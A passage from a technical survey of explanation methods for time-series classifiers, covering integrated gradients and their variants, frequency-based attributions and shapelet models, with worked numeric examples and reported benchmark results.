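In the toy classifier, f = 0.10 + 0.40b + 0.40bc, the letters have so far been either 0 or 1. Integrated gradients needs the values in between, so let b = 0.5 mean that segment B is halfway between its reference values and its own. On the straight path, b and c both equal α. The gradient for b is 0.40 + 0.40c, which rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and averages 0.60. The gradient for c is 0.40b, which rises from 0 to 0.40 and averages 0.20. These are the SHAP values, and segment A again gets zero. The sum approaches them as the number of steps grows:

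| Steps | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.250 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.610 | 0.210 | 0.820 |
| 100 | 0.602 | 0.202 | 0.804 |
| Exact integral | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

The exact attributions always add up to f(x) − f(r). This property is called completeness and corresponds to SHAP's efficiency. It holds because the change in output over a tiny step is the sum of each point's gradient times the distance it moves, so adding up all the steps gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness to check the approximation. With four steps, the total is 0.90 instead of 0.80, so the sum needs more steps.

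Completeness fails if the output jumps, as it does for decision trees. Kinks are usually harmless, but *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) mentions an exception in which the classifier returns the larger of two inputs and the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The inputs are equal along the whole path, so the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it. Passing the completeness check also doesn't show that the credit went to the right points, since any division of 0.80 among them would pass.

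### The attributions depend on the path

Any smooth path from r to x gives attributions with the right total, but different paths divide that total differently. Restoring segment B completely before C gives each of them 0.40, while restoring C first gives B 0.80 and C nothing. SHAP averages over all such one-at-a-time paths, whereas integrated gradients uses only the straight line from r to x. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this choice by proving that the straight line is the only single path that always treats two interchangeable inputs equally. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as SHAP does, can also achieve this.

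The agreement with SHAP in the toy example is a special case. Suppose the classifier is instead

f = 0.10 + 0.40b + 0.40bc³.

Since 0³ = 0 and 1³ = 1, all eight outputs for kept and removed segments stay the same, and so do the SHAP values. But the average gradient for b is now 0.40 + 0.40 × 1/4 = 0.50, and for c it is 1.20 × 1/4 = 0.30, so 0.10 of the integrated gradients credit moves from the knock to the echo.

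Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the general rule that, when the reference is zero, integrated gradients divides credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. In bc³ the exponents are 1 and 3, so C receives three quarters of the joint 0.40. SHAP divides the credit equally whatever the exponents are. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer dividing by exponent. Their example is a function that contains one input to the power of 100 and another to the power of 1, where equal credit seems to ignore how the function works.

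Their argument is convincing if the intermediate values occur in practice, because the two toy formulas differ only at those values. With a full knock and an echo at half strength, the first returns 0.70 and the second 0.55. If real machines produce echoes of every strength, the second classifier needs a stronger echo to reach the same score, and an explanation should reflect that. But if every echo in the training data is either complete or absent, nothing in training determines the output for half an echo. Two networks could then give the same output for every series they will ever process and still receive different attributions. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to networks that agree on all inputs, including impossible ones.

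SHAP also depends on unfamiliar inputs because it mixes intact and replaced segments. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such mixtures produce artefacts. They also describe a case where SHAP and integrated gradients disagree. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller along the whole path, while SHAP gives each input half. They consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

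Several later methods change the path. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026) lists Guided IG, which uses the gradients to choose the path; a method that averages over random paths; and Spectral IG, which restores a signal's frequencies in order.

### What a reference of zero means

Zero is the usual reference for time series. When each series has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a reference of zero is a flat line at the series' own mean. The attributions then explain the difference between the model's outputs for the recording and for that flat line.

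When the series has mean zero and the reference is zero everywhere, the factor xᵢ − rᵢ becomes xᵢ, so a point exactly at the mean always gets an attribution of zero. If a network recognises an arrhythmia by a pause between two beats, and the curve stays at its mean during the pause, the pause will get zero attribution however much the network relies on it.

The classifier also has to assign the flat line to some class. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with an output near zero, so that the attributions explain the prediction and not just its difference from the reference output. But a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all be near zero. If a GunPoint classifier returns 0.90 for "gun" on a flat line and 0.92 on a real recording, the attributions add up to only 0.02 and leave the other 0.90 unexplained.

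Medical researchers have looked for more meaningful references. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes that a reference should contain no evidence for the class, be a plausible input and stay close to x. Zeros and noise are meant to satisfy only the first of these. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a resting electrocardiogram, so that the attributions relate to how the signal differs from rest.

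A real recording used as the reference has to line up in time with the one being explained. If the reference is (0, 4, 0, 0) and the observed series is (0, 0, 4, 0), the halfway point on the path is (0, 2, 2, 0), which has one low, wide bump instead of a sharp peak. The method will also attribute part of the output to the loss of the reference's peak, even if the two series show heartbeats that differ only in when the recording began.

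### Why scaling keeps the shape

With a reference of zero, every series on the path is αx, a scaled-down copy of the original. Halfway along, (−1, 2, −1, 1, −1) becomes (−0.5, 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The peaks keep their positions and relative sizes, so a knock never appears without its echo. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) argue in *TIMING* that integrated gradients therefore can't show what happens when the relationship between different times breaks down.

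They also object that the scaled copies may be out-of-distribution. This is certain for standardised data, because every training series has a standard deviation of 1 and the halfway copy has 0.5. The problem can be severe for a network that standardises its own input. It gives the same output for αx at every α above zero, so the output changes only at the very start of the path. The gradients become enormous near that point, and individual attributions keep growing as the number of steps increases, while their total stays at zero. Such networks usually add a small constant before dividing, which limits the growth but leaves almost all of the change in a tiny stretch near zero. The completeness check would at least reveal the problem.

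### TIMING

TIMING, which Jang and colleagues used in their experiments, keeps some segments of the series at their true values while the rest moves along the path.

1. Choose a position α on the path and scale the whole series to αx.
2. Draw n random segments, each in one randomly chosen channel and with a length between a set minimum and maximum. Put the true values back in these segments.
3. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability for this mixed series. Ignore the gradients of the kept points.
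4. Move to the next α, draw new segments and repeat.
5. For each point, average the gradients from the steps in which it was not kept, and multiply the average by the point's value.

In symbols, the attribution is

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xᵢ given that point i is scaled ] dα,

where E is the average over random segments. The obvious way to compute this is to follow a complete path for each choice of segments and average the results. Jang and colleagues prove that the average can go inside the integral, so a single pass with a new draw at each step is enough. An explanation took 0.04 seconds on their hospital data.

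In the toy example, suppose each segment keeps its true values half the time. B's gradient is 0.40 + 0.40c. When C is kept, c = 1, and when it isn't, c averages 0.5 along the path, so c averages 0.75 overall. B receives 0.70, and C receives 0.30 by the same reasoning.

| Method | B and C with bc | B and C with bc³ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.60 and 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.30 |
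| TIMING, segments kept half the time | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.65 and 0.35 |

TIMING's attributions add up to 1.00 although the output changed by only 0.80, so completeness is lost. The method measures B's effect partly with C fully present, and C's effect partly with B fully present, so it counts some of their joint effect twice. If all the other segments always kept their true values, B would get 0.80 and C 0.40, the same values as removing one segment at a time from the intact series. TIMING lies between that procedure and integrated gradients. It is also less sensitive than integrated gradients to the difference between bc and bc³.

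Jang and colleagues accept this loss in order to look at each point in many contexts, but users also lose the simple check on the number of steps. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026), which averages over references spread along the straight path, also gives up completeness, but by a known amount. Its attributions add up to the output for x minus the average output over those references. For the toy classifier with evenly spread references, the total should be 0.90 − 0.43 = 0.47, which a user can still check.

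Keeping some segments at their original values brings the series closer to x, which Jang and colleagues expect to make it more like the classifier's training data. It also creates jumps at the segment edges. If the original is (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2) and the middle segment keeps its values while the rest are halved, the result is (1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1), with two jumps that the original doesn't have. For a convolutional network that responds to jumps, this series may be less typical of the training data than a smooth, smaller copy.

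### Does keeping segments help?

Jang and colleagues tested the idea on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. A recurrent network used 48 hours of data in 32 channels to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They calculated the cumulative score by removing the 50 top-ranked values one after another and adding up the changes in output, so a higher score is better. They also included a version that scales individual points at random, to separate the effect of segments from that of randomness.

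| Method | Removed values become zero | Removed values become the average |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.172 |
| Random points, 30% scaled | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| Random points, 50% scaled | 0.353 | 0.175 |
| Random points, 70% scaled | 0.354 | 0.174 |
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.177 |

With zeros, the best version with random points scores 0.012 higher than integrated gradients, and using segments adds another 0.012. The amount of data kept probably doesn't explain the second gain. TIMING drew 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours at each step, which, allowing for overlaps, leaves roughly 40% of the values scaled, well within the range that the random versions covered. Long segments seem to matter, since scores with a maximum length of 10 hours ranged from 0.345 to 0.358, hardly better than with random points.

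These gains are small compared with the uncertainty. With zeros, the standard errors are about 0.021, which is larger than each step of 0.012 and only slightly smaller than the full gain of 0.024. With averages, the standard errors are about 0.011, and no two methods differ by more than 0.005. The consistent order is encouraging, because differences between methods that explain the same networks may vary less than the scores themselves, but it doesn't establish that segments are better than random points.

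The clearer gain also comes from the less realistic test. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, used a generative model's error to measure how unusual MIMIC-III series become when values are removed. The error was 0.840 when zeros replaced those values, 0.222 with averages and 0.093 with the last earlier value.

Kim and colleagues also propose SWING, a method for systems that make a new prediction every hour. It explains why a prediction changed by using a path made of real data. If a three-hour window moves from (5, 5, 6) to (5, 6, 9), the path runs through windows from the patient's record, joined by short straight lines. Averaging over two reference windows makes the attributions add up to the change in the prediction, which is a form of completeness. On another MIMIC-III task, with gaps filled by the last earlier value, the cumulative score (multiplied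 by 1,000) was 13.4 for integrated gradients, 15.0 for TIMING and 23.9 for SWING.

The advantage was less clear for changes over 24 hours. A version with a zero reference and a straight path scored 45.8, compared with 41.1 for the full method, although the full method was much better at identifying values that didn't matter. SWING also needs earlier windows, which a single GunPoint recording doesn't have.

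### Attributions to frequencies and other components

*Time series saliency maps* leaves the straight path alone and changes what receives the credit. Like Rezaei and Liu, it places an inverse transform in front of the classifier. If T turns the series x into components z = T(x), and the reference r into s = T(r), the attribution of component i is

φᵢ = (zᵢ − sᵢ) × ∫ ∂f(T⁻¹(z))/∂zᵢ dα,

with the gradient taken along the straight line from s to z. This works directly when the components are real numbers. The Fourier transform produces complex numbers, whose two parts together record the size and timing of each wave. The extension computes an attribution for each part and adds the two. Completeness still holds, provided that T has an inverse and both are differentiable.

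With the earlier classifier |x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄| / 4, the series (3, 1, 3, 1) and a reference of zeros, the gradients are 1/4, −1/4, 1/4 and −1/4 all along the path. The time points therefore receive attributions of 0.75, −0.25, 0.75 and −0.25. If the series is split into frequencies instead, its constant part, 2, receives 0 and its alternating part receives 1. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, but only the second makes it obvious that the classifier responds to alternation.

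The two maps come from the same gradients. A straight line between two sets of Fourier components is also a straight line between the two series, so the method computes gradients at the same scaled-down copies as before and only regroups the results. The regrouping makes the map easier to read but doesn't make the path more realistic. The cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of the Fourier components and transforms them back, does produce a different path.

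*Time series saliency maps* tests the method on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, where the wearer's movements interfere with the pulse signal. Attributions over frequency distinguished an accurate estimate from an inaccurate one, which a map over time could not have done. In one recording, the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, and the attributions were concentrated on the heart's frequency and its double. In another, the error was 27 beats per minute, and the attributions were on frequencies unrelated to the heart.

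Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimates by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. Part of that gap exists because deleting one frequency alters the whole series. Deleting random frequencies changed the estimates by only 9 beats, which suggests that the ranking matters too. But most randomly chosen frequencies carry little of the signal, so deleting the strongest frequencies instead would be a stricter test of the ranking.

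A second test used a transformer that detects epileptic seizures. The transform was independent component analysis, which separates the mixed signals from scalp electrodes into statistically independent sources, such as seizure activity and muscle noise. Keeping only the top-ranked source changed the seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random source.

The best transform varies with the data. With zeros as replacements, the cumulative score on Freezer was 0.726 for the cepstrum and 0.252 for Fourier components, but on Wafer, a semiconductor manufacturing dataset, it was 0.647 for the cepstrum and 0.772 for Fourier components. Analysts have to choose the transform based on what they know about the signal, and *Time series saliency maps* warns that a poor choice can produce a clean-looking but misleading map.

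## How shapelet models find patterns and classify with them

A shapelet model classifies a series by measuring how closely it matches certain short patterns, called shapelets, so it needs no separate procedure such as LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients to explain it. The earliest shapelet models use only these matches to decide the class. Some recent ones add a neural network that also uses other information, so their shapelets account for only part of the output.

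### The distance from a series to a pattern

A shapelet s is a list of L numbers. To compare it with a longer series x, the model slides it along and computes the squared distance to every window of L consecutive points. The distance from the series to the shapelet is the smallest of these:

d(s, x) = min over j of Σ (xⱼ₊ₗ₋₁ − sₗ)², with l running from 1 to L.

For the shapelet (1, 3, 1) and two series of six points, there are four windows each:

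| Series | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The first series contains the pattern exactly, and the second never comes closer than a distance of 5, so any threshold between 0 and 5 separates them. Some authors take the square root of the distance or divide it by L, which makes shapelets of different lengths easier to compare but doesn't change which window matches best.

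The pattern can occur anywhere in the series because only the best match counts. The series (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1) is also at distance 0, although its peak comes two steps later. However, the distance doesn't show where the match was.

### Searching every subsequence

The idea dates from 2009, when Ye and Keogh, in *Time Series Shapelets*, proposed finding the best pattern by trying every subsequence of every training series between a minimum and a maximum length. For each candidate, the search takes three steps:

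1. Compute the candidate's distance to every training series and sort the series by distance.
2. Try a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring distances, and calculate how well it separates the classes.
3. Keep the candidate and its threshold if they separate the classes better than any pair so far.

Information gain measures how well a split separates the classes. With two classes, a group with a share p of its series in one class has entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero if all the series belong to the same class. The gain is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy of the two groups, weighted by their size. Ye and Keogh give an example with six series of class A and four of class B, for an entropy of 0.673. A threshold puts five of the A series on the near side and the remaining A with all four B on the far side. The near group has entropy 0 and the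 far group 0.500, so the gain is 0.673 − 0.250 = 0.423.

Many candidates can have the same gain, especially in small datasets. In the example with two series, six of the eight candidates of length three separate the series perfectly, including (0, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1). Ye and Keogh suggest preferring the longest candidate, the shortest, or the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The last rule selects (1, 3, 1) here. The pattern that a user sees as the explanation may therefore have been chosen by a tie-breaking rule from several that classify the training data equally well.

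One shapelet and one threshold can only divide the data in two, so Ye and Keogh built a decision tree, repeating the search at each branch. They converted the outlines of three types of arrowhead into time series and trained a tree on 36 of them. The first shapelet picks out the Clovis type, and the second separates the Avonlea type from a mixed group. The tree classified 80% of 175 other arrowheads correctly, compared with 68% for a method that copies the label of the most similar training example. Such a tree classifies a series using only its distances to a few shapelets and the threshold for each.

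Searching for shapelets is slow. The Trace dataset has 200 series of 275 points. With lengths from 3 to 275, each series has 273 + 272 + … + 1 = 37,401 candidates, or 7,480,200 in all, and Ye and Keogh estimate that trying them would take about three days. The number of distances to compute grows with the square of the number of series, n, and the cube of their length, T. Each distance also takes longer to compute when the candidate is longer, so Wang, Emonet and colleagues put the total work at n² × T⁴ in *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* (2019), which means that doubling the length of the series multiplies the work by 16.

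Ye and Keogh use two shortcuts that leave the result unchanged. One is to stop computing a window's distance as soon as the running total reaches the best distance so far. In the second series above, the best distance is 5 when the search reaches the last window, (1, 0, 0). After two points the total is already 9, so the third isn't needed.

The other shortcut drops a candidate before all its distances have been computed. Suppose the best gain so far is 0.423, and the search has computed five of ten distances for a new candidate. It then assumes that the other five series fall wherever they would raise the gain most. If the gain is still only 0.291, as in Ye and Keogh's example, the candidate can't beat the best so far, and the search moves on. On 160 recordings of lightning with 2,000 points each, the plain search took about five days, and the two shortcuts together made it roughly a thousand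 times faster. How much time they save depends on how early the search finds a good candidate.

### The shapelet transform

A tree uses one shapelet at a time. The shapelet transform, which Lines and colleagues introduced in 2012, separates the search for shapelets from the classification. It first selects K shapelets and then replaces each series with a list of its distances to them. Any classifier for tabular data, such as a support vector machine or a random forest, can use this list.

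Suppose that a machine's knock looks like (1, 3, 1) and its echo like (2, 2). Four recordings then become four pairs of numbers:

| Series | Content | Distance to (1, 3, 1) | Distance to (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 1, 0, 2, 2) | Knock, then echo | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) | Knock only | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2) | Echo only | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 0, 1, 3, 1) | Echo, then knock | 0 | 0 |

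A classifier can combine the two distances to detect that both patterns are present, but it cannot tell the first recording from the last, because their distances are identical. No classifier trained on these distances can apply the rule that an echo counts as evidence only after a knock. A series with three knocks would also look the same as a series with one.

The prediction still depends only on shapelets, but how the classifier combines them may be hard to follow. A random forest that uses hundreds of shapelet distances is a black box, even though each distance has a clear meaning. HIVE-COTE 2.0 combines four classifiers, and shapelets explain only one of them.

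The transform doesn't make the search faster. According to Wang and colleagues, its training time also grows with n² × T⁴. Fast Shapelets, a 2013 method, converts the series into symbols to narrow the search, but is less accurate. On ElectricDevices, with 8,926 training series, Fast Shapelets finished in 12 minutes, while the original search was still running after 48 hours.

### Learning the shapelets

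Grabocka, Schilling and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Time-Series Shapelets*, avoid the search by treating the values of the shapelets as trainable parameters. For two classes, the model computes the distances M₁ to M_K from a series to its K shapelets and returns the probability

p = σ(w₀ + w₁M₁ + … + w_K M_K), where σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ).

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights and the shapelets together in small steps that reduce the classification error. Each step moves a shapelet towards the matching window in a training series if a smaller distance would reduce the error on that series, and away from it if a larger distance would.

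The minimum in the distance formula is awkward for this purpose, because its gradient jumps when a different window becomes the best match. Grabocka and colleagues replace it with a soft minimum, a weighted average over all windows. If Dⱼ is the distance to window j,

M̂ = Σ Dⱼ e^(αDⱼ) / Σ e^(αDⱼ),

where α is a negative number that gives close matches more weight. For the two series in the first table, the result depends heavily on α:

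| α | (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 7.00 | 7.50 |
| −0.1 | 5.04 | 6.89 |
| −1 | 0.003 | 5.03 |
| True minimum | 0 | 5 |

With α = −0.1, the first series gets a distance of 5.04 even though it contains the pattern exactly. Drawing the shapelet over its best match would then be misleading, because the other three windows also contributed to the distance. A strongly negative α avoids this. *Generalised Interpretable Shapelets for Irregular Time Series* (2020) considers the soft minimum unnecessary, because the ordinary minimum already has a gradient almost everywhere.

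Grabocka and colleagues report significantly better results than 13 competing methods across 28 datasets. Training also takes much less computation, which Wang and colleagues put at n × T² × the number of classes. Doubling the series length T therefore multiplies the work by 4 instead of 16.

Like the tree, this model classifies a series using only its distances to the shapelets, but it combines those distances in a simple weighted sum. Its weakness is the shapelets themselves.

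### Why a learned shapelet may resemble nothing in the data

A searched shapelet is a genuine piece of a training series. A learned one can take any values, and unrealistic values often separate the classes better. If the middle value of (1, 3, 1) rises by t, the distance to the peaked series becomes t² and the distance to the flatter one t² + 4t + 5. The difference between them, 5 + 4t, grows without limit:

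| Shapelet | Distance to the peaked series | Distance to the flatter series | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 5, 1) | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| (1, 13, 1) | 100 | 145 | 45 |

Neither series contains a 5 or a 13. The exaggerated shapelets work because the peaked series is closer to them than the flatter one, though both are far away. The training objective does little to prevent this exaggeration. In the version Lipiński presents for students in *Time Series Classification with Shapelets*, it penalises large weights but not unusual shapelets. The penalty can even encourage exaggeration, because a larger difference in distance lets the model reach the same confidence with smaller weights.

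Wang and colleagues address the problem with adversarial regularisation, a training scheme borrowed from networks that generate realistic images. Their classifier is a small convolutional network whose kernels serve as shapelets. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these kernels from real subsequences. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Adjust the classifier, including its shapelets, to reduce classification errors.
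2. Adjust the discriminator D so that it gives real subsequences higher scores than shapelets. Its loss is the average of D over shapelets minus the average of D over real subsequences, plus a penalty that keeps the scores from changing too steeply between the two.
3. Adjust the shapelets to raise their own scores, by minimising the negative of the average of D over shapelets.

The first step favours patterns that separate the classes, and the third favours patterns that resemble real data. In the published plots, the shapelets lie much closer to the training series than those of the 2014 method. The same network without the discriminator produces unrealistic kernels, so the improvement comes from the regularisation. However, the scheme encourages this resemblance without guaranteeing it.

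Making shapelets more realistic reduces accuracy. Over 85 datasets, Wang and colleagues' network averaged 0.80 without the discriminator and 0.76 when regularised with it. On Adiac, a dataset with 37 classes, accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.40. They describe the regularised network's average as comparable to the 2014 method's 0.77.

### Convolution kernels as shapelets

Another problem with using plain kernels as shapelets is that a kernel's response is a weighted sum, so it can be high because the values are large, even if the shapes differ. The kernel (1, 3, 1) gives 11 for an exact match but 25 for the flat window (5, 5, 5). A high response in Wang and colleagues' classifier therefore doesn't prove that the pattern is present, even if the kernel looks realistic.

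Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Kernels Can Be the Best Shapelets*, show which correction is missing. The squared distance between a shapelet s and a window u is |s|² + |u|² − 2 s·u, where s·u is the convolution's output and |s|² is the sum of the squared values of s. The shapelet distance is therefore

d(s, x) = −2 × max over windows u of [ s·u − (|s|² + |u|²) / 2 ].

For the exact match, the bracket is 11 − 11 = 0. For (5, 5, 5), it is 25 − 43 = −18, which gives a distance of 36. ShapeConv, the layer Qu and colleagues build on this formula, is therefore a convolution with a correction for size, followed by a maximum. It computes the same distance as the original definition and can use the fast hardware routines developed for convolutions.

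To keep its shapelets realistic, ShapeConv initializes them with averages of training windows and adds a penalty equal to the average squared distance from each shapelet to the nearest real subsequence. In the example above, the penalty is 0 for (1, 3, 1), 4 for (1, 5, 1) and 100 for (1, 13, 1), so it grows quickly as a shapelet becomes more exaggerated. A second penalty discourages shapelets from resembling each other. However, Qu and colleagues choose the strength of both penalties by accuracy on held-out data. If exaggerated shapelets classify better on some dataset, this procedure will select a weak penalty.

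ShapeConv averaged 0.851 on 125 univariate datasets, slightly more than ROCKET's 0.842. Qu and colleagues also report that ShapeConv trains about a thousand times faster than the 2014 method on Herring, a dataset of herring ear-bone outlines. Some of that speedup may come from differences in software. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the 2014 method with a modern library, its training time on ElectricDevices fell from 2,323 minutes to 71.

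ShapeConv reduces a series to its distances from a set of shapelets, which a small neural network then combines. A user can see that a series is close to one shapelet and far from another and still not know how the network weighed the two. Qu and colleagues also put the ShapeConv layer in front of a recurrent network to detect epileptic seizures. That model has 2,688 shapelets, and its later layers make it even harder to trace how matches lead to a prediction.

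### The shapelet bottleneck model and InterpGN

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on Time Series Classification Using Interpretability Gated Networks*, return to a simple final step. Their shapelet bottleneck model first converts each distance into a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of the pattern:

p = exp(−ε² d),

where d is the smallest squared distance and ε controls how quickly the score falls. With ε = 1, the shapelet (1, 3, 1) scores 1 for the peaked series and 0.007 for the flatter one.

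This conversion also makes exaggerated shapelets much less useful, because a shapelet now has to come close to real data to be of any use. The shapelet (1, 5, 1), for example, scores only 0.018 for the peaked series and practically 0 for the flatter one, so it hardly separates them. Wen and colleagues found that shapelets looked less like the series when the distance was compared with a learned threshold instead.

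The model then computes a total for each class by multiplying each presence score by that class's weight for the pattern and adding the results. A positive weight means that the pattern counts towards the class, while a negative weight means that it counts against the class. The decision depends only on these scores and weights. A further penalty keeps many weights near zero. The model learns separate shapelets for each channel, by default ten for each of six lengths, which makes 360 for the six channels of BasicMotions.

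The scores record neither when a pattern occurred nor how often, and patterns in time may miss a difference in frequency. Wen and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck model with a deep network in a hybrid called InterpGN. The deep network receives the whole series. A gate η determines how much each part contributes:

total for class c = η × (bottleneck total) + (1 − η) × (deep network total).

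The gate depends on the bottleneck model's confidence. If that model assigns the C classes the probabilities q₁ to q_C, then

η = (C × Σ q² − 1) / (C − 1),

which is 1 if one class has all the probability and 0 if all classes are equally likely. Suppose that the only shapelet is (1, 3, 1), with weights of 2 for "peak" and −2 for "flat". The peaked series gets totals of 2 and −2, a probability of 0.98 and a gate of 0.93. For the flatter series, both totals are nearly zero and so is the gate, which leaves the decision to the deep network. An absent pattern produces no confidence in this model, so the flat class needs a shapelet of its own.

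The deep network can determine the class even when the gate gives the shapelets more than half the weight, because the totals being weighted can be any size. Suppose the bottleneck totals are 1 and −1. The first class then has a probability of 0.88, and the gate is 0.58. If the deep network's totals are −2 and 2, the combined total for the first class is 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × (−2) = −0.26, and the model predicts the second class.

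InterpGN can also switch the deep network off when the gate exceeds a chosen threshold, so that the prediction comes from the shapelets alone and they fully explain it. The default threshold is 1, which the gate can't exceed, so the main results use a mixture of the shapelet and network predictions for every series. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced average accuracy by only 0.0035.

Across 30 multivariate datasets, accuracy averaged 0.726 for the bottleneck model, 0.746 for the deep convolutional network and 0.760 for the hybrid. The gate averaged 0.41 with five shapelets per length and channel, and 0.44 with ten. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hybrid stays interpretable for most samples, but the deep network received more than half the weight on average. Anyone who presents InterpGN's shapelets as the explanation of a prediction should also report the gate.

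### SoftShape

SoftShape (2025) doesn't rely on a fixed list of shapelets. As *INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes it, SoftShape divides each series into segments, marks a set number of them as important and encodes these separately from the rest. It then models the interactions between segments to make a prediction, so unlike the shapelet transform, it can take account of how patterns relate to each other.

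However, the segments marked unimportant also contribute to the prediction. Lee and colleagues object that this makes it unclear which patterns were responsible. If a series has 20 segments and the model marks four as important, the other 16 may each have a small effect but together change the predicted class. Highlighting segments is better understood as ranking the evidence than as showing all of it. Lee and colleagues' own model, INSHAPE, sets the values of unselected segments to zero before the final classification.

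*AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps all segments and calculates the total for each class as the exact sum of one contribution per segment. If three segments contribute 1.2, 0.3 and −0.1, the total is 1.4, with no remainder. But the model compares each segment with an average over the whole series before computing its contribution. The 1.2 may therefore partly reflect values elsewhere in the series, even though the sum assigns it to one segment.

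## What a shapelet model shows about one series and about a class

A trained shapelet model can be explained globally or locally. The global explanation is the set of patterns and their weights for each class, which is the same for every series. The local explanation is how closely each pattern matches a single series, usually shown by plotting the pattern over the stretch it fits best.

Suppose a shapelet bottleneck model, which multiplies each pattern's presence score by a class weight, has learned three patterns from machine recordings.

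| Pattern | Weight for "fault" | Score in recording 1 | Contribution | Score in recording 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock | 2.0 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Dip | −1.5 | 0.80 | −1.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Echo | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Total** | | | **0.80** | | **0.94** |

A ranking of patterns by weight can misdescribe a single prediction. The knock has the largest weight, but recording 2 contains no knock, and its total comes almost entirely from the echo, which has the smallest weight.

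Wang and colleagues combine the two views for a series from HandOutlines, a dataset of hand contours. One plot draws the most influential shapelets over the series. A second plots every series in the dataset by its responses to the two most important of these shapelets. The series being explained lies in a region that contains only its own class, so a user can see that these two shapelets are enough to classify it.

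### How much a few patterns leave out

Samsten (2024) makes the usual case for shapelet models, that their components are inherently explainable. If a model uses only the distances between a series and the shapelets, the complete explanation is faithful by construction, because anyone with all the distances and weights can recompute the output. But a plot can show only a few of the 360 shapelets that the bottleneck model uses by default for BasicMotions. If the top three contribute 3.0 to the class "running" and each of the other 357 contributes −0.01, the total is −0.57, and a plot of the top three would show strong evidence for a class that the model rejects.

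Drawing a shapelet over its best match can mislead in another way, because every series has a best match, however poor. For example, the smallest distance between the shapelet (1, 3, 1) and any window of the series (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) is 5, and two windows tie at that distance. A plot would still place the shapelet's peak over one of them, although the series contains no such peak. It would also show the match's position, although the classifier receives only the distance.

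Lee and colleagues, who developed INSHAPE, measured how much a short list of shapelets omits. They tested three earlier models on the 128 UCR datasets: the 2014 learned-shapelets model, the shapelet bottleneck model, and ShapeNet, which picks its shapelets by clustering subsequences. They ranked each model's shapelets by absolute weight, then classified with only the top one, two or three.

They also recorded coverage, the share of time points under at least one shapelet, and overlap, the share under more than one. In a series of ten points, shapelets over points 1 to 4 and 3 to 6 give a coverage of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.2.

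| Model | Accuracy, all shapelets | Accuracy, top three | Coverage, all | Coverage, top three | Overlap, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shapelets (2014) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| ShapeNet | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Shapelet bottleneck model | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Random guessing would average about 0.28 accuracy on these datasets, so the top three shapelets alone preserve little of the models' accuracy. Using all the shapelets restores the accuracy but marks nearly the whole series.

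The test is somewhat harsh. It ranks shapelets by weight, which in the machine example would have put the echo last even for recording 2. A ranking by contribution might do better. Lee and colleagues also don't mention refitting the remaining weights, which the models had learned for the full set. With the 2014 method, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40, as the number of shapelets rose from one to three, which would be odd if the weights had been refitted each time. The results are good evidence that the top few shapelets don't explain these models' predictions, but weaker evidence that a shapelet model can't work with only a few, because none of the three models was trained to.

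### How INSHAPE selects segments

INSHAPE has no fixed list of patterns. It selects a few segments from each series and classifies the series from those alone.

The first step is to divide the series. INSHAPE uses PELT, a change-point method that minimises

Σ cost(segment) + β × (number of cuts),

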